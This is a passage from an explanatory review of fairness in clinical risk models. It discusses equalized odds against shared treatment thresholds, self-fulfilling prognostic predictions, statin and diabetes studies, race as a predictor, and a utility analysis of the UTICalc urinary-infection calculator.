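A third possibility is to treat the patients with the highest estimates until the places run out. This effectively raises the threshold, and a model with equal error rates at the original threshold may have unequal ones at the new threshold. The hospital should therefore compare error rates at the threshold its capacity allows. This comparison accounts for the limited number of places but does not settle who should get them.

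Staff attention may be limited even when a treatment is plentiful. Each alert takes time to read, so false alarms for one patient can delay the response to another. This limit applies to Rajkomar and colleagues' example of an alarm for patients who may need intensive care, because a rapid response team can be at only one bedside at a time.

### Past care and self-fulfilling predictions

An accurate record of an outcome can still mislead if bad care contributed to that outcome. *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018), an editorial published with the paper by Rajkomar and colleagues, describes a hypothetical algorithm meant to prevent the overtreatment of cancer. The algorithm identifies patients who are likely to die soon, and doctors withhold further treatment from them. If patients from certain minorities have had poorer survival in the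 past, the algorithm will select more of them.

Whether this is fair depends on why they died. If their tumours were genetically resistant to the therapy, stopping it might be appropriate. If earlier doctors had treated them badly, withholding treatment now would repeat the injustice. Goodman and colleagues also consider that patients may have done poorly even with the right therapy because they couldn't afford transport to follow-up visits or had poor food and care at home. If so, help with transport might do more for them than either continuing or stopping the drug.

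The algorithm could be equally accurate under all three explanations. Death is an unambiguous label, and a model that predicted it with the same false positive and false negative rates in every group would satisfy equalized odds. But the model predicts what happens to patients under the care given in the past, while the doctor needs to know what would happen under each treatment available now.

Using such a model can also make its predictions come true. van Amsterdam and colleagues define a policy as harmful if some group of patients does worse under it than before, and as self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises once doctors start using it. They show that a policy can be both. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. It uses tumour growth rate to predict six-month survival, and gives radiotherapy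 only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

The following numbers are invented to show the effect on accuracy. There are 100 patients of each type, and the model predicts survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
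|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 25 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more patients die within six months under the new policy, but the model's AUC improves, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the policy was working well. If fast-growing tumours were more common in one ethnic group, that group would suffer more of the harm.

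The reverse can happen when doctors treat high-risk patients successfully. If a model estimates a 20% risk of a heart attack and statins reduce the actual risk to 12%, the model appears to overestimate risk, and its AUC may fall because fewer high-risk patients now have heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw a beneficial policy for this reason. They also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that was well calibrated on old records can stay well calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes treatment only for patients to whom it makes no difference.

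This result complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose patients in two groups have an estimated risk of 20%, and treatment reduces it to 12% in one group but has no effect in the other. After a few years, the model will look well calibrated for the group that gained nothing and badly calibrated for the group that benefited. If a developer "corrected" the estimates to 12% for the group that benefited, its members could fall below a 15% treatment threshold and lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

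The proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into only two types. Real policies are more complicated, so the results are best taken as examples of what accuracy can fail to detect, without establishing how often this happens. In this setting, a policy of treating high-risk patients can be self-fulfilling only if the treatment harms at least some people, which makes statins a relatively safe case. The danger is greater when doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis.

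*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that level. Once the hospital stops offering them ECMO, their survival may get worse, which seems to confirm the rule. If ECMO later improved enough to save more of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would have no new cases to learn from.

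*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Both kinds make it harder to learn from mistakes. If doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, the prediction did not change whether the patient survived, but the doctors still can't tell from the death whether they were right.

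*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Developers could also look for patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. This would help where such patients exist, but doctors probably had reasons for treating them, such as signs of strength missing from the records. Their survival may therefore overstate how well untreated patients would have done with treatment.

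### The defence of accuracy as a measure

Pfohl and colleagues anticipated most of these objections in 2019. They listed preferences, differences in treatment effect and limits on a health system's capacity among the things their utility formula ignores. They added that past discrimination may have corrupted the labels in records, in which case predicting those labels more accurately leads to more discrimination. They also mentioned alert fatigue. The main objection they omitted is that using a model changes the outcomes by which people judge it.

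Pfohl and colleagues defended their framework by arguing that other researchers make the same assumptions without stating them. Anyone who uses a model's performance to measure benefit or test for bias implicitly assumes that errors translate into harm in a simple and uniform way. They cited the paper by Rajkomar and colleagues and some of their own earlier work as examples. They considered the framework worth using as long as researchers regularly re-examine the assumptions while developing a model and after putting it into use.

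That is a fair reply to critics who themselves compare error rates, since an explicit assumption is easier to check than a hidden one. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be true. A year later, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah were more critical of the whole approach and warned of an "erroneous conflation of model performance metrics with an accrual of benefit". They recommended using fairness criteria to monitor a clinical model only if researchers can interpret the results in light of how the resulting intervention affects patients.

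Accuracy still has a practical advantage over outcomes because a hospital can measure it before using the model. Rajkomar and colleagues also argue that a model that makes disproportionately many errors in a disadvantaged group is likely to lead to unequal outcomes. If a model misses half of the heart attacks in one group and a tenth in another, it would be reckless to use it for years just to see whether doctors compensate. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to investigate, even though equal error rates are weaker evidence that the groups will benefit equally.

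At this stage, a hospital can go beyond accuracy by comparing the label with laboratory results, looking for trial results in each group, asking patients how they feel about the treatment, and counting the places available. It can then combine these findings with the error rates to forecast benefit, though the forecast may be wrong.

Checking the forecast requires data on patients' health after the model is in use. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European medicines regulators called for monitoring of AI models in use, but seemed to focus on predictive performance. They recommend tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well. Simple comparisons of outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time. They consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised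 trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers have access to the model and the rest do not. Differences in their patients' outcomes then show the effect of the whole policy, including ignored alerts and ineffective treatments.

Goodman and colleagues likewise call randomised trials medicine's established method for evaluating interventions that nobody fully understands. They would consider a policy fair only if every identifiable group gains something from it and no group is harmed to benefit another. This standard is less demanding than equal benefit but still hard to verify. A trial large enough to show that a model helps patients on average may include too few members of a small minority group to show whether it helps that group.

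## Whether enforcing equal error rates helps any group

Even if all six premises hold, making error rates equal can leave every group worse off. The distribution of risk differs between groups, so a rule that makes the best decision for each patient will usually miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another. To make those shares equal, doctors would have to treat some patients whom treatment is expected to harm more than help, or withhold it from some who are expected to benefit.

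### One threshold for every group

Suppose a model is calibrated within each group, and each kind of result has the same utility for everyone. Then, by the definition of t*, treatment has a net benefit on average for patients whose risk is above t* and a net harm for those below it, whichever group they belong to. Each group therefore does as well as the model's estimates allow if doctors treat everyone above t* and nobody below it. In their 2022 study of statins, Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the best threshold is the same for every group.

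Calibration in the whole population is not enough for this argument. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example of a model that is calibrated overall but does worse for men than treating none of them and worse for women than treating all of them. To see how this can happen, suppose t* is 10% and equal numbers of men and women receive each estimate. Among patients with an estimate of 15%, 6% of the men and 24% of the women have the outcome. Among those with an estimate of 8%, 4% of the men and 12% of the women do. The averages match the estimates, but doctors treat men whose 6% risk is below t* and leave women untreated even though their 12% risk is above it.

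A model may need to use the sensitive attribute to be calibrated within groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults from a national health survey, treating screening as worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model that ignored race and ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have been screened when their risk was too low to make it worthwhile.

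### Why the error rates differ

Two new hypothetical groups, C and D, are eligible for a treatment with t* at 10%. In group C, half of people have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 5%. In group D, 10% of people have a risk of 20% and 90% have a risk of 5%. The model estimates these risks correctly. Doctors treat everyone with a 20% risk and nobody with a 5% risk, so no patient could expect to do better under a different decision.

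Of every 1,000 people in group C, 125 have the outcome, and doctors treat 100 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Of every 1,000 people in group D, 65 have the outcome, and doctors treat 20 of them, a sensitivity of 31%. Doctors also treat 400 of the 875 people without the outcome in group C, a false positive rate of 46%, and 80 of the 935 in group D, a rate of 9%.

The policy has low sensitivity in group D because most of the group's cases occur among the 900 people at 5% risk, whom it leaves untreated. Doctors can't tell which 45 of them will have the outcome, and treating all 900 would do more harm than good, so the low sensitivity doesn't show that the policy neglects the group.

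In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether doctors apply the same standard to two groups depends on how they treat patients close to the threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including patients far above or below it, so neither equal nor unequal error rates show whether the standard is the same.

The table compares four policies for groups C and D, all using the same risk estimates.

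| Policy | Sensitivity, C and D | FPR, C and D | Net benefit, C | Net benefit, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10% threshold | 80%, 31% | 46%, 9% | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| Treat more of D until sensitivity is equal | 80%, 80% | 46%, 74% | 0.056 | −0.024 |
| Treat all of D | 80%, 100% | 46%, 100% | 0.056 | −0.039 |
| Best policy with equalized odds | 43%, 43% | 24%, 24% | 0.030 | 0.002 |

To raise group D's sensitivity to 80%, doctors would have to treat 640 of the 900 people at 5% risk. Treatment would do these people more harm than good on average, and group D would do worse than if nobody in it were treated. The false positive rates would still be unequal.

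Equalized odds requires changing who gets treated in both groups. The policy in the last row withholds treatment from a random 232 of the 500 people at 20% risk in group C and treats a random 157 of the 900 people at 5% risk in group D. With these estimates, no other policy that satisfies equalized odds does better for either group.

Enforcing equal error rates helps some people in group D, because doctors then treat 28 of the 65 who will have the outcome, up from 20. But doctors also treat 149 more people who don't need it. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one necessary treatment, so the eight additional necessary treatments offset only 72 of the 149 unnecessary ones.

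Equalized odds also widens the overall gap between the groups. With λ at 1, subgroup net benefit under the shared threshold is 0.931 in group C and 0.946 in group D. Under equalized odds, it falls to 0.905 and 0.937, which roughly doubles the gap. Group C, which was already worse off, loses more.

Treating everyone in both groups would also satisfy equalized odds, because sensitivity and the false positive rate would both be 100% in each group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports that extreme thresholds can shrink gaps between groups in this way, and warns that smaller gaps do not show that predictions have improved.

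The diabetes data show the same conflict on a smaller scale. With a shared threshold of 1.5%, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a false negative rate of 1.7% for white patients and less than 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would then be screened even though screening isn't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss worthwhile screening.

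### The statin study

Developers can also pursue fairness while training a model, which might improve predictions for a neglected group instead of just moving its threshold. Pfohl and colleagues tested several such methods in 2022 on American insurance claims from 2007 to 2019. Their cohort contained 5,802,865 people aged 40 to 75 with no earlier record of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. The estimated ten-year incidence of heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease was 8.3% among Asian, 10.4% among Hispanic, 11.0% among white and 13.6% among Black patients.

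The researchers calculated net benefit at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which American guidelines used to define intermediate and high risk. They assumed a statin lowers everyone's risk by 27.5%. They derived this figure from trial evidence that risk falls by 22% for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol. Average LDL in the cohort was 3.01 mmol/L, and a moderate dose lowers it by about 43%, or 1.29 mmol/L, so the relative reduction in risk is 1 − 0.78^1.29, or 27.5%.

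The threshold then implies how burdensome the treatment is. At a risk of 7.5%, a statin reduces risk by 0.275 × 7.5%, or about 2.1 percentage points. If treatment is only just worthwhile at that risk, its burden must be as bad as a 2.1% chance of a heart attack or stroke. A threshold of 20% implies a burden as bad as a 5.5% chance.

The first experiment compared ordinary training, which fits one model to everyone's data, with three alternatives. One trained a separate model for each group. Another added a penalty when the model's AUC or average prediction error differed between a group and the whole population. The third, worst-group training, gave more weight to whichever groups the model predicted worst. The researchers compared the results by sex, by race and ethnicity, by combinations of these, and for patients with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

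Ordinary training usually produced the highest AUC in every group. Separate models sometimes came close, especially for the larger groups, but the fairness penalties and worst-group training typically did substantially worse. But some alternatives were better calibrated for certain groups and gave them slightly more net benefit.

To find out whether these gains came from better calibration, the researchers introduced calibrated net benefit, which is a model's net benefit after its threshold is corrected for miscalibration. For example, if patients with an estimated risk of 10% actually have a risk of 7.5%, doctors who want to treat at a risk of 7.5% should set the model's cut-off at 10%. After this correction, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. The slight gains had come from better calibration near the threshold, and a hospital could get them more simply by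 moving the cut-off.

### Penalties for unequal error rates

A second experiment penalized violations of equalized odds at five strengths, from 0.01 to 10. Without a penalty, sensitivity and FPR were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, the same order as the groups' incidence. Stronger penalties brought the groups' error rates together, but AUC fell in every group.

The two weakest penalties improved calibration because the ordinary model had modestly overestimated risk in every group, and a mild penalty happened to reduce that error. Net benefit changed little, though it may have risen slightly at the 20% threshold. This is an exception to the claim that fairness penalties do harm, but this advantage also disappeared once the ordinary model had a corrected threshold.

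Strong penalties pushed the estimates towards the average incidence, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk patients. Net benefit clearly fell in every racial and ethnic group at both thresholds. More of the loss came from treating at the wrong level of risk than from ranking patients less accurately, so correcting the thresholds recovered most of it. But this also brought back the differences in error rates, which were then about as large as without any penalty, or larger.

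Risk equations fitted to six long-running American heart studies, with 25,619 participants, gave similar results. With an equalized-odds penalty, people with an estimated risk of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4%, and people with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. Doctors following the guidelines would therefore have offered statins to people at lower risk than intended and classified many people at very high risk as intermediate risk. The 44% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 33% to 54%), but even the lower end is well above 20%.

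By contrast, recalibrating those equations separately for each group made the estimates more accurate for every group at 7.5%, but moved the groups' false negative rates further apart. At 20%, recalibration made the estimates less accurate for some groups, including Black men, perhaps because the data included too few high-risk people to estimate the correction well.

Penalties also performed poorly in an earlier study by Pfohl and colleagues, published in 2020, which covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for unequal error rates made predictions worse for every group. Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. One raised the AUC for predicting whether Black patients would return to hospital within 30 days from 0.66 to 0.69. That result is tentative because the test set probably contained only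 about 45 Black patients who returned. The study also measured only predictive performance, so a fall in AUC doesn't establish a fall in benefit.

The 2022 statin study has a different weakness, which is that about 82% of the cohort had incomplete follow-up. These people had no recorded event before they left their insurance plan, died or started a statin within the ten-year period. To compensate, the researchers gave extra weight to similar people whose outcomes were known. This works only if the recorded characteristics adequately explain who drops out. People who start statins may be at higher risk in ways that claims data don't show, which could distort the estimated incidence. The comparison between training methods is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, since every method used the same weighting.

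### What changed between 2019 and 2022

Stephen Pfohl was the lead author of both the statin study and the 2019 paper that argued for equalized odds in some clinical models. In 2022, he and his co-authors wrote that judging fairness by equalized odds is "likely to be misleading" when incidence differs between groups. They found no error in the earlier algebra. Under the assumptions set out earlier, equalized odds still gives groups equal benefit among people who will have the outcome and among people who won't.

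Pfohl and colleagues mainly changed their assumption about the best available prediction. In 2019, they measured a model's utility by how close it came to perfect prediction, and considered it crucial that the optimal predictor satisfies equalized odds. A perfect predictor satisfies it because its sensitivity is 100% and its FPR is zero in every group. In 2022, they instead assumed that doctors know only a patient's risk, and judged each decision by the expected result at that risk. The best model under this assumption usually violates equalized odds, as it does for groups C and D.

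The aim changed as well. In 2019, a fair policy had to maximize total utility and make utility independent of the sensitive attribute. In 2022, the aim was to give each group as much utility as possible, whether or not the amounts were equal. Under the shared threshold, group C gains five times as much per person as group D. The statin study is therefore good evidence that enforcing equal error rates can reduce benefit, but it is not evidence that ordinary training benefits groups equally.

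### Conditions on the argument

The case for a shared threshold depends on several conditions, most of which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. One is that any bias in the recorded outcome is the same across groups. When the bias differs, they recommend looking for a less biased outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, since equalizing error rates measured against the biased outcome would not remove that bias.

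Another condition is that there is enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined what happens when there isn't, using lung cancer screening as an example and data from 480,488 UK Biobank participants. The best threshold was a 1.5% risk, which would have selected just under 5% of people for scans. When the researchers allowed scans for only 3%, they had to choose between maximizing the benefit overall and maximizing it for the most deprived fifth of participants.

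The choice among the best available policies made little difference to overall benefit, which varied by 0.8 per 10,000 people, measured in people free of lung cancer, while benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A lower threshold for deprived patients would be easy to defend because it would reduce overall benefit so little. But its purpose would be to help the worst-off group, and it might not bring the error rates closer together.

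The best threshold also differs between groups if the utilities do. It is higher for a group in which treatment works less well or is more burdensome. Evidence of such differences can justify different thresholds, but those thresholds would produce equal error rates only by coincidence.

Finally, a calibrated model can still predict poorly for one group. Suppose the hospital's records contained so little useful information about group D that the model gave everyone in it an estimate of 6.5%, the group's average risk. The model would be perfectly calibrated for group D, but nobody's estimate would reach the 10% threshold, and the 100 people at 20% risk would go untreated. The group's net benefit would fall from 0.011 to zero.

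Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could deliberately discriminate by basing its risk estimates on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. The estimates might be calibrated for each racial group, yet the bank would refuse loans to creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk neighbourhoods.

A sensitivity of zero in group D would be a useful sign of a problem, and the hospital would need better information about the group's patients. Lowering the threshold would be the wrong response, because a cut-off below 6.5% would select everyone and reduce net benefit to −0.039.

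### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the case against enforcing equal error rates. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) focus on calibration within groups, but note that the right criterion depends on how doctors will use the model. Tests of *KAISEN*, the auditing tool mentioned earlier, are more favourable to adjusting thresholds, which reduced differences in error rates on synthetic records more consistently than the other methods tested. KAISEN's developers stop short of recommending this for real patients, and a hospital can't tell from a smaller gap in error rates whether net benefit rose or fell.

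The most detailed support comes from Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They worked out how the best possible model would perform under each of several kinds of difference between groups. Even with unlimited, representative data, the model was not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of these cases.

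Equal error rates followed automatically in only one case, where the model ignored group membership and the groups differed only in how common the disease was. Patients with the disease looked the same in every group, as did patients without it. But group membership is informative here, because the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group with more disease. In simulations, models that used group membership generally had higher net benefit, although they often gained sensitivity but lost specificity, or the reverse.

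The researchers also propose a way to tell whether a gap in performance comes from the spread of risk. They reweight the whole population to match one group's distribution of risk estimates, then compare its performance with that group's. In the example, reweighting group C so that only 10% of it had a risk of 20% would lower its sensitivity to 31%, the same as in group D. The spread of risk would therefore explain the entire gap.

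The method was tested on simulated data and on American census records about income and health insurance, so its usefulness for clinical models remains to be shown. It can also miss serious problems. A calibrated model that has little predictive information about one group could pass the test, because the comparison starts from the model's own risk estimates.

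## Studies that measured accuracy and benefit together

Two recent studies compared clinical models with and without race as an input, measuring both accuracy and benefit. Removing race made estimates much less accurate for some groups in one study and made error rates much more equal in the other, but average benefit barely changed in either. The researchers calculated benefit from estimated risks and assumed utilities, without following patients.

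### The dispute over race as a predictor

The argument for including race is that it can make risk estimates more accurate. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that doctors should treat race like any other characteristic that changes the probability of illness, whether or not it causes the illness. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give the example of lung cancer models, where race partly stands in for exposure to carcinogens and access to health care.

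Critics reply that such models encourage doctors to think of races as biologically different, and may stigmatize patients or steer care away from them. For example, critics feared that the equation laboratories used to estimate kidney function would give Black patients lower priority for transplants because it adjusted for race. A version without race has largely replaced it. Similarly, a calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted higher chances for white women than for Black or Hispanic women, and some researchers suspected that doctors counselled women differently as a result. The developers produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy for each group.

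A modest worry about stigma or trust may be reason enough to leave race out of a model if patients lose very little benefit as a result, but the worry would have to be more serious if many people would miss a treatment they need.

### Three diseases, with and without race

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated this loss for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They used a national health survey of American adults for the first two, and a screening trial with about 54,000 participants for lung cancer. For each disease, they started with a recommended model that includes race, such as the pooled cohort equations for heart disease.

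They then averaged race out of each estimate. Suppose a model gives a risk of 9% for a Black patient and 7% for a white patient who are otherwise alike, and 20% of people with their other characteristics are Black. The estimate without race is 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 7% = 7.4% for both.

The resulting estimates were badly miscalibrated for some groups. Estimates of heart disease and lung cancer risk were too low for Black people. Lung cancer estimates were too high for Asian and Hispanic people, and breast cancer estimates were too high for Asian people. White people's estimates changed little, because an average over all groups stays close to the estimate for the majority.

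Coots and colleagues measured benefit by giving a value of 1 to treating or screening someone who has or will have the disease, and subtracting an amount c for everyone treated. A person with risk r gains r − c on average. This gain must be zero at the threshold t, so c = t, and treating someone with risk r is worth r − t. A true positive is worth 1 − t and a false positive −t, so the total is (1 − t) × NB, where NB is net benefit as defined earlier. The two measures are nearly the same at these thresholds.

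| Disease and intervention | Threshold | Same recommendation with and without race | Benefit without race, per 10,000 | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer: preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer: CT scans | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The benefit of a model without race is its gain over treating or screening nobody. Adding race increased that benefit by about 0.5% for heart disease, 4% for breast cancer and 1% for lung cancer. The groups with the worst miscalibration gained the most. These were Black people for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. But no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease.

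### Why the gains were small

A better estimate helps a patient only if it changes the decision. If removing race lowers someone's estimated risk of heart disease from 20% to 16%, the estimate is four percentage points too low, but the doctor still recommends a statin. The Black patient in the example above doesn't get that recommendation, because 7.4% is just under the 7.5% threshold. But with a true risk of 9%, that patient would have gained only 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 from the statin.

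Judging by the published figures, these patients were usually close to the threshold. For heart disease, about 200 people in every 10,000 got a different recommendation, and their total gain was 2.0, or about 0.01 each. Their risk was therefore about one percentage point from the 7.5% threshold on average. The same calculation gives an average distance of about 0.35 points for lung cancer and 0.16 for breast cancer.

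This explanation should apply wherever doctors set the threshold at the point where treating and not treating are equally good. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), the same team found that 84% of Asian adults would get the same advice about diabetes screening with or without race in the model, even though some had about twice the risk that the model without race estimated.

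Across 50 million people, an average gain of 2.0 per 10,000 is worth as much as 10,000 more correct treatments with no more unnecessary ones. The gains go entirely to the few people whose recommendation changes, so an average over everybody understates what a better estimate is worth to them.

The lung cancer models also show that judging by benefit and judging by equal error rates can lead to different choices. In the review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, the model that includes race has false negative rates of 10% for Black, 13% for white, 28% for Asian and 44% for Hispanic people at a 2% threshold. Removing race raises the risk estimates for Asian and Hispanic people and lowers them for Black people, so it would probably bring these rates closer together. A hospital that judged the models by equality of opportunity might therefore prefer the one without race. Yet Hispanic people, who had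 the highest false negative rate, gained the most from including race, because a more accurate model spares many low-risk people an unnecessary scan.

### Larger gains when treatment is scarce

If there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, the cut-off has to be higher than the point of indifference. Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only people with a heart disease risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population, could get statins. In that case, adding race to the risk model increased the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533.

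Patients whose risk is near a 12% cut-off benefit clearly from a statin. Suppose a Black patient's risk is 13%, but a model without race estimates it at 11%. Adding race to the model gets this patient a statin, with a benefit of 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055, nearly four times the gain in the earlier example. In the researchers' simulation, more people's treatment decisions also depended on race at the higher cut-off.

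But some patients are worse off, such as a white patient whose estimate falls from 12.5% to 11% and who no longer gets a statin that would have been worth 0.035. With ample supply, better estimates can help every group at once, but here they partly move treatment from one group to another. Coots and colleagues expect this shift to reduce disparities in their examples because it directs treatment towards groups at higher risk. They also applied the same cut-off with and without race, so the number of people treated could differ, and part of the gain for Black patients could come from treating more people overall.

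Statins are not scarce, so the example is mainly a guide to other decisions, such as who gets an organ transplant. For breast cancer, adding race to the model made little difference even under rationing.

### The assumption that the estimates with race are correct

Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race give the true risks, so when treatment is plentiful, adding race improves every decision it changes. The study could therefore find that adding race helps or makes no difference, but not that it does harm. Its more informative result is that the gains were small even under an assumption so favourable to using race.

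The assumption is doubtful for heart disease. The newer PREVENT equations give much lower estimates than the pooled cohort equations, so many people whom the study placed near 7.5% may have had a much lower true risk. The pooled cohort equations also have versions only for Black and white patients, and guidelines allow doctors to use the white version for everyone else. With that approach, the study could not detect a difference in heart risk between Asian, Hispanic and white people who were otherwise alike.

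For breast cancer, the survey lacked some of the model's inputs. The researchers generated each woman's number of affected close relatives at random, using national rates for her racial or ethnic group, and entered her biopsy history as unknown. The gain of 0.49 per 10,000 is therefore more an illustration than an estimate of what would happen in a clinic.

Averaging race out of an estimate may also exaggerate how much a model loses without race, because developers would normally train a new model and could add predictors that partly replace it. But in the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, adding income, insurance, family history and other details did not remove the miscalibration.

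The other major assumption is that correct treatment or screening benefits everyone equally. Coots and colleagues checked this assumption for age and found that both versions of each model correctly selected people of very similar ages. They did not have comparable evidence on race. Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than white women but have a 40% higher death rate from it. If prevention does more good for Black women, their treatment threshold should be lower, and including race could be more beneficial than the study suggests.

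### UTICalc and its two stages

The second study concerns UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors diagnose urinary tract infections in children under two who have a fever. About 7% of such children in emergency departments have a urinary tract infection. They can't provide a urine sample on demand, so doctors often have to collect one with a catheter, which is uncomfortable.

The calculator works in two stages. It first estimates the risk of infection from characteristics such as the child's age and temperature, and recommends a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. It then combines these characteristics with the urine test results, and recommends antibiotics if the risk is at least 5%. In the first stage, the current version instead advises testing if the risk is above 5%, and leaves the decision to doctors and parents if it is between 2% and 5%.

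The original 2018 version gave Black children lower risk estimates than other children, which matched the available evidence. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that the odds of infection were 2.44 times as high in other children as in Black children (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 3.20). But the lower estimates made Black children with an infection less likely to reach the 2% threshold.

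In May 2021, the board of the American Academy of Pediatrics voted to retire its guideline on urinary tract infections because of how it used race. The 2022 version of UTICalc replaced race with the duration of the fever and whether the child had had a urinary infection before, and its overall accuracy was similar. An earlier comparison of the two versions, *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model* (Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran, 2024), found that it was impossible to improve every measure of fairness at once.

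Anderson and colleagues returned to the comparison in 2026 and added expected utility. Their test data had complete information on 292 children, 112 of whom were Black.

### A decision tree with utilities from dollar costs

The team's decision tree starts with whether doctors use a catheter. If they do, the urine test is positive or negative, and they decide whether to give antibiotics. The child may or may not have an infection, and the team assumes that 10% of infections resist the drug. If doctors don't use a catheter, they give no antibiotics, and any infection persists until a second visit.

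The utility of each result depends on what a patient or insurer might pay. An emergency visit costs $900, or $1,300 with a catheter, plus $23.67 for inserting it. Antibiotics cost $4. To convert a cost into a utility, the researchers subtracted a constant k from it, squared the difference, and rescaled the results so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. They set k at $1,117.50 so that, at a risk of 2%, using a catheter and not using one would have the same expected utility in the tree. The last column below shows the utilities calculated from the published formula and costs.

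| What happens | Total cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 | 0.996 |
| No catheter, untreated infection | $1,804 | 0.642 |
| Catheter, no antibiotics, no infection | $1,324 | 1.000 |
| Catheter, no antibiotics, untreated infection | $2,228 | 0.007 |
| Catheter, antibiotics, no infection | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, antibiotics, infection cured | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, antibiotics, resistant infection | $2,232 | 0.000 |

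Some of these values make little sense as measures of a child's welfare. A healthy child scores slightly higher with a catheter than without one, because squaring penalizes a cost well below k as much as one equally far above it. The same untreated infection scores 0.642 if the child never had a catheter and almost zero if the child did.

With these utilities, the tree would recommend a catheter for every child, but Anderson and colleagues report that it recommended one for only 56% to 59%. They presumably used slightly different numbers from those they published. A k of about $1,105 would put the point of indifference close to 2%.

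Using prices also leaves out most of the medical harm. An unnecessary course of antibiotics counts as only $4, with nothing added for side effects or for making bacteria more resistant. The utilities always favoured giving antibiotics without a test, so the researchers removed that option from the decision tree. A missed infection counts as the price of a second visit and a course of antibiotics. But *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) points out that missed infections can progress to sepsis and may scar the kidneys.

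### Whether the UTICalc revision changed the utility gap

The table gives the main results. The gap in utility is the average for other children minus the average for Black children, so a negative number means that Black children had the higher average.

| Measure | 2018 version | 2022 version | Change | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.438 | 0.141 | −0.297 ± 0.149 | below 0.0001 |
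| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | −0.0005 ± 0.0013 | 0.536 |
| Gap in expected utility | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | 0.0083 ± 0.0027 | 0.437 |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the revision made predictions fairer but did not make outcomes fairer. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The utility gap shrank by more than half, and the p-value of 0.437 means only that chance could explain the reduction, not that the two versions were equally fair. In a sample this small, the test could easily miss a real improvement.

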